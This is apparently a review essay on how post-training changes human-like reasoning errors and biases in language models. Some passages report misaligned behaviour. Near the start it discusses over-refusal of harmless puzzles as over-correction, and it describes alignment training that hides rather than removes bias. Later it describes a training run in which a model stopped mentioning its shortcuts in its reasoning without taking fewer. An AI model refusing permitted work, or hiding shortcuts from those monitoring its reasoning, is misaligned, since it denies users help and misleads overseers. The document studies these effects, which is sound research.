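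**Refusals** are a common form of over-correction. In the 2024 study, Llama 2 70b failed to answer 41.7% of the time, which may be an example. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and a model that declines a harmless puzzle seems to be applying that training too widely. But the study did not test the base model, and the two smaller Llama 2 chat models almost always answered, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

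The refusals also make the model's errors look rarer than they were. Llama 2 70b was the only one of the seven models with no human-like errors, but it answered in only 70 of its 120 runs, and 46 of those answers were wrong in other ways. Its error rate was 38% across all runs but 66% when refusals are excluded.

Some refusals are reasonable. In Oh and Demberg's replication, about 20% of the small Llama 2 model's responses did not clearly choose a case. In their tests, such responses were typically statements that the model could not choose between the two cases, sometimes because both involved people's deaths. Oh and Demberg regard that as a good response in principle, but they had to exclude it from the analysis, so the preferences they calculated describe only the scenarios in which the model made a choice.

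Refusals can also affect measures of social bias. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a broader benchmark than the dataset of the same name, reports almost no stereotyping in three models, but they often refused to answer ambiguous questions about people. A model that declines to answer cannot express a stereotype, so its low stereotyping score is weak evidence that training has removed the underlying association.

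### Stated and indirect bias

Resnik argues that a model learning only from patterns in text cannot separate facts, such as that dogs bark, from stereotypes that are just as common in writing. Fine-tuning can then change what the model says about a group without removing the associations it learned in pretraining.

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argue that alignment training, which fits models to human preferences and values, trains a model to give the unbiased answer while the biased association still drives its decisions. Most of their evidence is about social bias. For example, a model will answer no when asked whether it prefers white people to Black people, but tests that never mention race can give a different result.

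In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave several widely used language models the same content in African American English and in Standard American English. The models were more likely to assign speakers of African American English lower-status jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death. When asked directly about African Americans, the same models described them in positive terms.

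This is good evidence that a finished model can pass a direct test and fail an indirect one. Marin-Llobet and colleagues support the separate claim that alignment training caused the gap with Hofmann's experiment and a 2025 study by Yachao Zhao and colleagues, which they say shows that alignment training reduces open bias but has no apparent effect on hidden bias. However, they say that outsiders without access to the models' internals or training data did nearly all the research they discuss. They ask developers to share versions saved after each stage of training, so that researchers can separate the effects of pretraining, fine-tuning and RLHF.

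Even if Marin-Llobet and colleagues are right about the gap, annotators may not have imposed the hidden bias. They criticise developers for overlooking the implicit biases of the people whose preferences developers use. But if the hidden bias is the same before and after alignment training, the training has failed to remove it rather than added it. The training does harm by making the bias harder to notice. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased model adopted its racial preferences, and resisted only when the bias was extreme.

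Their claims about reasoning are less well supported. They write that language models reproduce the catalogue of human cognitive biases and often exaggerate them, citing Cheung and colleagues among others. That study supports their claim for omission bias, but its other main finding was that models are biased towards answering "no", which people are not.

Reasoning may have a gap like the one between stated and indirect bias, since the models that Avena and colleagues tested did worse on famous puzzles when they were disguised. However, that could come from memorising the originals in pretraining and need not involve corrective training. There is more direct evidence that correction can hide a fault in a model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which an accidental penalty on that reasoning made the model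 mention its shortcuts less often, though this did not mean that it took fewer.

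## Whether corrected models reason less like people

Fine-tuning can remove one human error from a model and introduce another, so tests of single biases don't show whether the model ends up more or less like people overall. Several research groups have therefore compared many models with large records of human answers. They measure human-likeness, which is how well a model's answers match or predict people's answers, including the wrong ones.

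### The rise and fall of intuitive errors

OpenAI's models at first made more humanlike errors as they grew larger, then abruptly stopped making them. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave ten models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, 150 problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, how long did it take to fill half the cave? The answer is 59 days, but it is tempting to halve 60 and say 30. The researchers called such answers intuitive errors and all other wrong answers atypical. They also gave 455 people a few of the problems each.

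| | Correct (%) | Intuitive error (%) | Atypical error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 55 | 7 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 15 | 21 | 64 |
| GPT-3 DaVinci-003 | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59 | 15 | 26 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96 | 0 | 4 |

The smallest models did not understand the questions, so they rarely made the mistake people make. GPT-1, for example, answered one problem with "a lot". DaVinci-003 understood the problems well enough to make that mistake, and made it more often than people did.

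The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their working, but this does not fully explain their success. When Hagendorff and colleagues asked for the shortest possible answer, ChatGPT-4 still solved 88% of the problems. Size probably does not explain it either, because OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by fine-tuning DaVinci-003 for chat. The researchers suggest that this training made more use of human feedback, or that the models had been exposed to many similar puzzles. Some of the puzzles are easy to learn. On one type, where the answer is a number already in the question, DaVinci-003's score rose from 2% to 92% when given two solved examples.

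Fine-tuning does not in general remove human errors. DaVinci-003 had already been through instruction tuning and RLHF when it made more intuitive errors than people did, and a further round of fine-tuning removed most of them. Itzhak and colleagues also found that it had the strongest certainty effect among the GPT models. Base models made intuitive errors too. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports them in 63% of answers from Meta's first LLaMA model and 56% from BLOOM, neither of which had chat training.

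### Predicting 26 million human responses

In a much larger study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared models directly with their own base versions. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses.

Each transcript records everything one participant read and did. In one experiment, people press one key for real English words, such as "bloodshed", and another for invented ones, such as "bunkpunk". The participant in the published example pressed the wrong key for "seaplane", so a model has to predict that mistake to do well on this item.

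The study measures how human-like a model is using the loss from supervised fine-tuning, computed on a participant's responses instead of a teacher's. The model receives the transcript up to a response, and the more probability it assigns to what the person did next, the lower the loss. A lower average loss means a more human-like model. The best model in the study, Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 1.557, the same as a model would get by giving every human response a probability of 21%.

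Binz and colleagues found that post-training made models less human-like in all three families they tested, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3. They report the difference as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. It averaged 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. These effects are small. If the losses followed bell curves, a *d* of 0.14 would mean that a random response from the reasoning model still had a lower loss than a random one from the base model 46% of the time. But the base model was more human-like in almost every comparison.

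A post-trained model could score worse merely because it is overconfident. Suppose 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B. A model that gives A a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives A 99% has an average loss of 1.39, because its loss is very large whenever someone chooses B. Both models give A the higher probability, so both predict 70% of people's choices correctly. Binz and colleagues therefore also counted how often each model's most likely answer matched the person's. Post-trained models did worse on this count too, so overconfidence cannot be the only cause.

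The gap has widened over time. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so a wider gap does not necessarily mean that new assistants predict people worse than old ones.

The largest gaps were in experiments on reasoning and language. For reasoning, Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models, gives a similar reason to expect a difference: developers select post-training examples for correct reasoning but don't remove the fallacies from pretraining text.

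This explanation is plausible for reasoning, but it can't account for the whole effect. Post-training also made models worse at predicting people's responses in the language experiments, some of which use word association, where there are no errors to correct. Training models to handle images, which isn't meant to correct their reasoning, had half the effect of reasoning training. Some of the lost human-likeness therefore looks like a side effect of further training on anything other than human behaviour. The study did not separate mistaken responses from those that were correct or a matter of taste, so it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from models no longer predicting human errors.

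### A model fine-tuned on people's answers

Fine-tuning makes a model more human-like when the training data are people's own responses. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presented Centaur, which Cheung and colleagues later used as a comparison in their study of moral dilemmas. Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on Psych-101, a smaller predecessor of Psych-201 with about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. The loss counted only the participants' responses, which nobody had marked as right or wrong, so Centaur learned people's mistakes along with the rest of their behavior.

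On participants outside its training data, Centaur's average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama. This is equivalent to raising the probability the model gives each human choice from 56% to 64%. Centaur also beat psychologists' specialised models in all but one of the experiments where such a model was available. In the 2026 study, it did better than its base model on tasks outside its training data. The improvement averaged *d* = 0.28, twice the size of the average decline from reasoning training.

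Centaur was less successful on logic problems. The researchers had kept all logical reasoning out of its training data, then tested it on people's answers to questions based on the American law school admission test. The loss fell from 1.92 to 1.65. If the questions had that exam's usual five options, a model that gave each option the same probability would have scored 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

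Centaur kept its scores on standard tests of ability and improved on some. So a model can become more human-like without becoming less capable, at least on those tests.

However, predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, until the odds swap after 50 rounds. A program that predicts players will repeat their last choice will usually be right, but if it plays the game itself, it tends to stay with the same machine after the swap. Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted people's choices better than the chat version of Llama did, but it adapted less well when it played, and in some runs it never switched.

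The choices in that test came from a standard learning formula, not real players. A card-sorting test in which the sorting rule changes without warning provides better evidence. People sometimes stick to the old rule for too long, and Centaur did so considerably more often.

The measure used for Psych-201 cannot detect this kind of failure. Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *mini-psych-agent*, point out that the model is always given the participant's actual earlier choices, so its own odd choices never affect what follows. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition because it includes no proposed mechanism of thought. A low loss is much weaker evidence that a model reaches answers as people do than that it predicts the answers people give.

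### Repeated games and single decisions

Post-training does not always make models worse at predicting people. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well 120 base models and post-trained versions from the same developers predicted 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games.

In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that shrinks with each round. In the persuasion game, a buyer decides 20 times whether to believe a seller who profits from every sale, whatever the product's quality. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price. The last set is the prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, each played for ten rounds. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one.

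For every decision, the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to an option, such as accepting an offer. They calculated how strongly these probabilities correlated with what people did, and the model with the higher correlation won the comparison. They left out pairs in which neither model predicted people reasonably well, or in which either model gave too little probability to the permitted answers.

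| Decisions | Base model won | Post-trained model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes | 81 | 13 |
| **All repeated games** | **213** | **22** |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

When both models in a pair received the same plain text, the base model still won five times as often as the other in repeated games, so the format of the prompts did not explain its advantage. The size of the advantage varied by game. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the typical difference in correlation was 0.36 in bargaining and 0.11 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes.

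The result reversed when people decided only once. It also reversed in the first round of the repeated bargaining games, where the post-trained model won 61 comparisons and the base model won 32. From the second round on, the base model won 82 and the post-trained model won four.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training gives models a normative bias, meaning that they predict what people ought to do instead of what people do. In games played once, people's behaviour is fairly close to game theory's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Across 2,416 such games, the equilibrium correlated with people's choices at 0.62, with the post-trained models' predictions at 0.41 and with the base models' at 0.28. When a game lasts several rounds, people retaliate, bluff and build reputations, and game theory describes them less well.

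But "what people ought to do" covers two standards here. The researchers attribute the bias mainly to annotators, who reward cooperative and fair answers. The Nash equilibrium of a single prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect, which is neither cooperative nor fair. A move towards equilibrium therefore looks more like the effect of learning textbook answers, which the researchers also mention as a possibility.

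Base models' advantage in repeated games may also come from being better at continuing one person's pattern, which has little to do with norms. They have trained only to continue text, and from the second round on, the prompt usually includes the person's own earlier decisions. Shapira and colleagues leave the use of history as an open question. The same explanation could apply to Psych-201, where each transcript contains everything the participant has done so far.

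It might also explain an apparent conflict over risky choices. Binz and colleagues found that post-training made models less human-like in every type of experiment, including choices between risks, but post-trained models were better at predicting the lottery choices. In Psych-201, a model has to predict one person's next choice from that person's session. In the lottery test, each problem is presented on its own, and the model has to predict what share of about 30 people chose each option. A model could predict these shares well but individual choices badly.

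### How a model can gain a human bias and become less human-like

These results and the finding by Itzhak and colleagues that instruction tuning strengthened human biases such as belief bias can both be true, despite seeming to contradict each other. One reason is that a bias score and a prediction score measure different things.

Suppose 40% of people answer "yes" to a neutral question and 60% answer "yes" when the wording is slanted, a bias of 20 percentage points. Suppose also that a base model gives "yes" a probability of 50% for both wordings, so it has no bias, and its average loss is 0.69. After fine-tuning, it gives "yes" a probability of 55% for the neutral wording and 95% for the slanted one. The model now has a bias in the human direction, but it exaggerates that bias to 40 points, so it predicts people's answers less well than before and its average loss rises to 0.97.

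Cheung and colleagues found, for example, that omission bias was stronger in the chat models than in people. Psych-201 includes the human answers from their research, so a model with an exaggerated omission bias would score lower there, even though people have the bias too.

**A model that makes fewer errors can still make a larger share of human-like ones.** *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses a formal theory of human reasoning to generate new problems and predict which fallacies people will commit on them. A larger share of errors matched the predicted fallacies in more capable models, as rated on Chatbot Arena. For example, if a weak model makes 60 errors, 15 of them human-like, and a strong model makes 20, 10 of them human-like, the strong model commits fewer human-like fallacies, but they make up half of its errors rather than a quarter.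 Studies of these two models would reach opposite conclusions about which reasons more like people, depending on whether they counted the fallacies or measured their share of all errors.

The choice of tasks also matters, because an average over hundreds of experiments can fall while a few biases grow. The chatbots that Grander and colleagues tested mostly beat people on the passport version of Wason's puzzle, but their answers to questions about word frequency fitted the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A model can evidently give the textbook answer to a famous logic puzzle and still show a bias on a less familiar task.

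Results also differ between model generations. The strongest evidence that fine-tuning adds classic biases comes from models of the GPT-3 era, which made the most human-like errors in Hagendorff and colleagues' tests. The Qwen results suggest that fine-tuning in 2024 changed human-likeness little and that later methods changed it more. This may be because developers have since put much more effort into training for correct reasoning, but Binz and colleagues did not test the cause.

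Even researchers from the same group have reached different answers with different measures. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 models in seven psychology experiments and summarised each model's behaviour in ten numbers, such as how much risk it took and how quickly it learned. Models with RLHF were on average 11.7% closer to people than models without it. The models made their own choices in this test, as Namazova and colleagues recommend. But the two groups of models also differed in other ways, and some of those with RLHF were large commercial systems whose base versions outsiders could not test. The 2026 study compared each model with its own base version, so it is better evidence about the effect of post-training, at least on how well models predict people.

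### Unlike people and still wrong

A model may predict people's responses badly because it avoids their mistakes, makes mistakes where they answer correctly, makes different mistakes from theirs, or answers differently when a question has no right answer. The average loss on Psych-201 does not distinguish these cases.

In a 2024 study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, Llama 2 13b gave the smallest share of human-like answers (8.3%), counting both correct and incorrect ones, and was also one of the worst reasoners. GPT-4 gave the largest share (73.3%), almost entirely because it was correct so often.

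*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of newer models, also found that a poor match with people is not a sign of better reasoning. It tested 50 models on 258 experiments on common sense, such as judging what caused an accident or what someone is thinking. In the text-only experiments, the best model's average answers explained 59% of the variation in people's average answers. Answers from one half of the human participants explained about 93% of the variation in the other half's answers, after a correction for the smaller samples.

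Only 11 of the experiments came with accuracy figures. In these, people were right 79% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini matched people's answers best in the experiments where it was most accurate relative to them (a correlation of 0.72). If it had differed from people because it reasoned better, the correlation should have been negative. But Wu and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that people do well, so the result may not extend to puzzles designed to mislead people.

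Larger models matched people better in *CogGym*, but Wu and colleagues did not compare models with their own base versions. Their result is therefore compatible with the widening gap in Psych-201, because larger models can become better at predicting people even if post-training makes each of them somewhat worse at it.

Many of the other experiments in *CogGym*, such as those about how much blame someone deserves or whether an action is morally permissible, have no answer key. If a model's judgments of blame differ from most people's, it has not corrected an error, and its judgments may reflect the views of whoever chose its training data.

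## Whether a model should make human mistakes

Musolesi's second question was whether people want perfect machines or ones that make mistakes as humans do. The answer depends largely on the machine's job. A model that plays a patient for trainee doctors should have some of a patient's misconceptions, but a model that advises a real patient should not. Human-like mistakes may also be useful in a model that isn't imitating anyone, because people may find them easier to catch or may work better with a machine that thinks as they do.

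### Standing in for people

Binz and colleagues found that post-training makes models worse at predicting people, and they want new training methods that preserve this ability. They suggest that trainee psychiatrists could practise on simulated patients, teachers could try out a curriculum on simulated pupils, and governments could see how people might respond to a policy before introducing it. A model that reasons too well would be little use for these purposes. If many pupils think that 1/8 is larger than 1/4 because 8 is larger than 4, a teacher cannot use a simulated pupil who never makes this mistake to test whether a lesson corrects it.

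Human errors seem appropriate in a simulation of humans, but it is difficult to reproduce the errors a particular person would make. A popular technique is to describe the person in the prompt. Binz and colleagues tested it by opening each transcript with interview questions and answers about the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, clinical diagnosis. This made almost no difference to how well models predicted that participant's responses, with effects between *d* = −0.02 and *d* = 0.02. The same was true in experiments on development, where a participant's age matters. Fine-tuning may work better, since it helped Centaur with tasks outside its training data, but that result was about participants in general, not any particular patient.

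A model can also give human-like answers for reasons that people don't have. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models choices between a standard and a premium version of a product, such as a jar of jam. Like people, every model chose the premium version more often when the prompt presented the purchase as a treat than when it presented it as a routine errand. According to the theory they were testing, people do this because thinking of a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. They checked whether models do the same by slightly varying the prices and the quality and measuring how strongly the choices responded. Across ten of the models and five kinds of prompt, only 26% of the combinations showed both a stronger response to quality and a weaker response to price.

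This matters when predicting the effect of a policy. A model that picks the premium jam as often as people do, but responds differently to its price, could predict today's sales correctly but get the effect of a tax wrong.

### Mistakes that people can catch

Institutions have long had safeguards against human error. Casinos rotate dealers because people make mistakes if they do one task for too long, and hospital staff count the instruments after an operation. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that such safeguards work because human mistakes are fairly predictable. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of what they know, make more of them when tired, and often admit when they don't know something. Someone who gets one calculus question wrong will probably get others wrong too, and will answer "I don't know" to some.

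Schneier and Sanders argue that language models make mistakes at seemingly random points and with complete confidence. A model might be as likely to claim that cabbages eat goats as to slip up in calculus. They think people could respond by training models to make more human-like mistakes or by inventing new safeguards for the strange ones. For the first approach, they suggest adapting RLHF to penalize unintelligible mistakes more than intelligible ones.

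People seem to expect models to fail the way people do. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* describes research on how people judge what a model can do from the answers they have seen. Someone who watches a person solve a hard problem can reasonably trust that person with an easier one. People reason the same way about models, but the researchers found that models don't have human patterns of expertise. A better model's correct answers can therefore lead people to trust it with related questions that it gets wrong. In situations where people gave more weight to wrong answers, simpler models outperformed GPT-4.

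When a model makes familiar mistakes, the person checking its answers may make them too. Someone who believes that the answer to Wason's puzzle is "E and 4" will approve that answer from a model, but might well question "K and 7". Counting instruments after an operation works because it doesn't rely on the memory that failed. Schneier and Sanders can reply that they mean this kind of safeguard. But then human-like mistakes are an advantage only where such a safeguard exists, and a person reading a chatbot's answer at home usually has only their own judgement.

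Models' mistakes may also be less random than the argument assumes. Schneier and Sanders themselves mention that people, like models, change their answers when the wording of a question changes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares people with 46 downloadable models on everyday problems about cause and effect. Changing one word so that the right answer changed misled people and models in similar ways.

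LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, looked for patterns in wrong answers to the ARC visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the task is to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the odd shape out should turn red and the others blue. The most common wrong answer fits a simpler rule, turning the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but not for the third.

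The researchers tried to reproduce each wrong answer by changing a few lines of a program that solves the puzzle. They managed this for 49% of people's wrong answers and for 51% to 63% of those from two reasoning models, one of which they ran at three levels of effort. Both people and models most often went wrong by basing the answer on the wrong feature, such as a shape's position. So about half of the models' errors on these puzzles followed a recognisable rule, which a person could in principle learn to expect.

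### Trust, cooperation and useful shortcuts

In their review of irrationality in AI, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that people may feel more comfortable with a machine that is slightly irrational or unpredictable. Some researchers they cite argue that a machine may even need human biases to work well with people.

There is little evidence for this. Studies have found that people trust machines with human-looking features more, but Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out that it is unclear whether human-like thinking has the same effect. They also acknowledge that a less rational machine may seem incompetent, and that people lose trust in an algorithm sooner than in a person. Even if errors did increase trust, people would be relying more heavily on a less reliable machine.

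Cooperation is a better argument than trust for having a model make human mistakes, but it requires the model to understand those mistakes, not to make them. A colleague who knows you underestimate how long jobs take can plan around it, and is more useful if they don't underestimate too. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi leave open whether a machine should correct its human partner's irrationality or adapt to it, though they suggest correction may be better where safety is at stake.

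Their review makes a stronger case for copying human shortcuts than for copying human mistakes. A robot could catch a ball by measuring the ball's speed and angle and calculating its path. Professional athletes just keep their eyes on the ball as they run towards it, and a robot that copied them would need to know only the angle of its gaze. Researchers also built two human biases into programs that sort things into categories, and the programs learned better from small and biased datasets. But a shortcut that gives good results with less information is not a mistake by the standard of bounded or ecological rationality. These examples support copying what people do well, but not copying the conjunction fallacy.

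### The case for an ideal standard

Someone who asks a model about a drug dose or a statistical test wants the right answer, and a wrong one is no more useful because people often make the same mistake. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi would put accuracy and truthfulness first in critical decisions, though they think creative work may call for originality.

Horter and colleagues defended correcting annotators' judgements by arguing that a language model lacks the limits on time and resources that excuse people's shortcuts, and their argument also applies here.

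Models have limits too, however, because reasoning takes computing time. LeGris and colleagues tested how well GPT-OSS-120B solved the ARC puzzles when it had less of it. The model solved 72% at high effort, 51% at medium and 25% at low, while people solved about 60% on a single attempt. As the effort fell, the rules behind the model's wrong answers became simpler. People's wrong answers also tended to follow rules simpler than the right one. LeGris and colleagues suggest that both people and the model settle for a rule that is good enough, as Simon described.

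This shows that limited effort causes errors in models too, but that doesn't make the errors desirable. The designers or the user can often pay for more computing, whereas a tired person can't get a better memory. A rough answer may still be the right choice when speed matters more than accuracy.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also argue that perfect rationality is an unrealistic goal in most environments. One of their reasons is that no general method can tell whether any given program will ever finish, so a machine cannot always know whether more calculation would produce an answer. That rules out a machine that can solve every problem, but a designer doesn't need one to get correct answers about Linda or a drug dose. A more practical ideal in their review is bounded optimality, which a program meets if no other program with the same computing resources would do better. This standard allows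 a model to make mistakes because it lacks computing power, but not merely because people make them.

Limited resources also don't explain some human-like biases in models. If they were the cause, larger models and longer reasoning should reduce the biases. Sun and colleagues found that neither reliably weakened the effect of presenting a purchase as a treat, and that reasoning could strengthen it. Kraishan found similar results with management scenarios. The purchase scenario is a poor test of error, though, because a shopper who mentions a treat when buying jam may be hinting that they want the better one.

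### Predicting a mistake without making it

Many uses need a model that gets the answer right and also knows how people get it wrong. Suppose a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days. A tutor who asks how long the colony takes to fill half the cave should know that the answer is 59 days and that many pupils will say 30. These don't conflict, because the second is a prediction about pupils, and it is correct if many of them do say 30.

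A model can in principle predict human errors without committing them, but models have tended to overestimate how rational people are. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models to predict which of two gambles people had chosen in 9,831 problems. They compared the predictions with the simple rational rule of taking the gamble with the higher average payoff. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with this rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule and only 0.61 with people's choices.

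Stopping the model from reasoning made its predictions less rational, and their correlation with the rule fell to 0.28. Their correlation with people's choices also fell, to 0.48. Liu and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices. It predicted less rational choices for monkeys than for people, and its predictions for monkeys were closer to what people had really chosen.

People overestimate each other's rationality in the same way. In a second experiment, the models judged how strongly each of 47 choices between groups of sweets suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Someone who picks one sweet over two others, for example, probably likes it a lot. GPT-4o's ranking of the choices had a correlation of 0.97 with a ranking by people, and both were close to the ranking you would get by assuming that the chooser is rational. A model can therefore seem to understand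 people well because it overestimates their rationality, as its users do.

These models date from 2024, and average payoff is a narrow standard, since expected utility theory allows people to be cautious. But the results show that correct reasoning and accurate predictions about people are separate skills, and that training for one may not produce the other. Liu and colleagues propose one model that meets people's expectations of good reasoning, without the human habit of giving up quality to save effort, and another that behaves as people do. They suspect, but did not test, that RLHF suits the first because annotators judge a chatbot by what they expect from it, and that supervised fine-tuning on people's writing suits the second.

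A single model might be able both to imitate human mistakes and to avoid them, if users could switch between the two. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that telling models to make rational decisions reduced their biases in economic and financial tasks. Centaur's results also suggest that one model can do both, since it became better at predicting people without getting worse on standard tests. The risk is that training a model for one kind of behaviour could also change the other. Lu and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a few hundred examples of one game, which changed its answers about self-driving cars. Using separate models avoids this risk but requires building and maintaining two.

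**If a model's use decides whether it should make human mistakes, we also need a way to tell mistakes from reasonable answers to a different question.** Browning and Theunissen recommend borrowing social scientists' pragmatic, pluralist approaches to strange behaviour, in which no single kind of explanation fits every case. Suppose a model answers that it is more probable that Linda is a feminist bank clerk than that she is a bank clerk. The model may have taken "probable" to mean "plausible", in which case it had a reason for its answer and the question needs rewording. But it may just favour whichever option comes last, and then there is no reason behind the answer and the fault is in the model.

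A charitable enough reader could find a reason for anything, but the two explanations make different predictions. If the model misunderstood the word, asking how many of 100 women fit each description should correct its answer. If it favours the last option, swapping the options should change its answer. When no rewording makes sense of the answers, it is fair to stop looking for a reason.

### What different mistakes are worth

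A clear advantage of a model that makes different mistakes from people is that each may catch what the other misses. Suppose a person and a model are each right on 80% of yes-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2) and they disagree in 32% (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If their errors are identical, both are wrong in 20% of cases and they never disagree, so the second opinion adds no information.

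On yes-no questions, when the two disagree, exactly one is wrong. A referee who always settled the 32% of questions in dispute correctly would raise accuracy from 80% to 96%. Without a good referee, the disagreements only identify questions where one answer is wrong. Tossing a coin would settle half of them correctly, leaving accuracy at 80%.

The benefit also depends on whether the model or the person is more accurate. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time, the person is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They would disagree in 23 of every 100 cases on average, and the model would be right in 19 of those. A person who overruled the model whenever they disagreed would lower accuracy from 95% to 80%.

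*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) measured how much people's errors overlap with models' errors. Each question gave the beginning and end of a short story and asked which of two explanations better accounted for what happened in between. Eight models answered all 160 questions, and 120 people answered 40 each. People were right 78.8% of the time overall, but 82.5% on questions that DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8% on those it got wrong. These figures imply that R1 answered about 143 of the 160 correctly. The last three rows of the table are calculated from them.

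| | Both wrong (%) | Disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two 80% reasoners, independent errors | 4.0 | 32.0 |
| Two 80% reasoners, identical errors | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| R1 and a participant, if errors were independent | 2.3 | 27.3 |
| R1 and a participant, as measured | 5.5 | 20.7 |
| R1 and a participant, greatest possible overlap | 10.6 | 10.6 |

R1 and a typical participant were both wrong on the same question more than twice as often as they would be if their errors were independent. A person answering separately would catch fewer than half of R1's mistakes, instead of the 79% expected with independent errors. Arthur takes this as evidence that models and people find the same questions hard. But some of the overlap may arise because the answer key was debatable for a few of the stories, which could also explain why people split almost evenly on the questions R1 got wrong.

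The overlap looks smaller on ARC puzzles. LeGris and colleagues report that the share of people who solved each puzzle correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34 with the models' success rates. The models' success rates correlated with each other at 0.49 to 0.82. Three of the four sets of model results came from the same model at different levels of effort, which accounts for some of that agreement.

But models from different companies also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 2,485 pairs of models. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more often if they were more accurate. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 science questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 14, compared with about five expected by chance. The sample is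 small, but both models tended to repeat these answers across runs. Schneier and Sanders recommend asking a model the same question several times, which catches answers that vary but not a wrong answer that the model gives every time. A second model may well give the same wrong answer.

If a person will check a model's work, training the model towards human errors would make the checking less useful. Correcting the errors that models share with people is worth more than the gain in accuracy alone, because the person checking is likely to miss those errors too.

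### Who chooses the standard

Developers now mostly decide which mistakes a model should make. Dentella and colleagues object that these judgements reflect the interests and experience of only part of the population, while a few companies' models serve nearly the whole world. They ask researchers to say clearly what they want to achieve by reducing cognitive biases before choosing which to remove.

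Developers have acknowledged that they may get this wrong. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the values and character it wants its models to have, Anthropic writes that parts of the document will probably look misguided, and perhaps deeply wrong, in retrospect. The company doesn't want its own flaws and mistakes to limit Claude's ethics, and it says people should keep the ability to correct the model partly because training is imperfect. This goes further than DeepSeek's remark about cognitive biases, which concerned the people who write worked solutions, not those who design the training.

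A company can admit to mistakes without revealing which ones it has made, and the company that wrote Claude's constitution also decides how to train on it and whether the training worked. The constitution is mostly about values and conduct. It sets one standard for reasoning, which is that Claude's confidence should match the evidence, but a well-calibrated model still needs an attitude to risk before it can recommend a gamble or a treatment.

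Marin-Llobet and colleagues propose a public register of cognitive and social biases in AI models, based on independent audits. Auditors would give every model the same tests and track changes to the tests, so that people could compare models and see whether new ones were better or worse. Some tests would be indirect, because a model may produce text condemning a bias that still affects its decisions. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also want developers to keep old models available and disclose their data sources.

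They don't think a register would achieve much without consequences, so they suggest four, each with a precedent in another industry:

- **Rising minimum standards**, as for the energy use of refrigerators. A new model could not be more biased than the current limit, and the limit would tighten over time.
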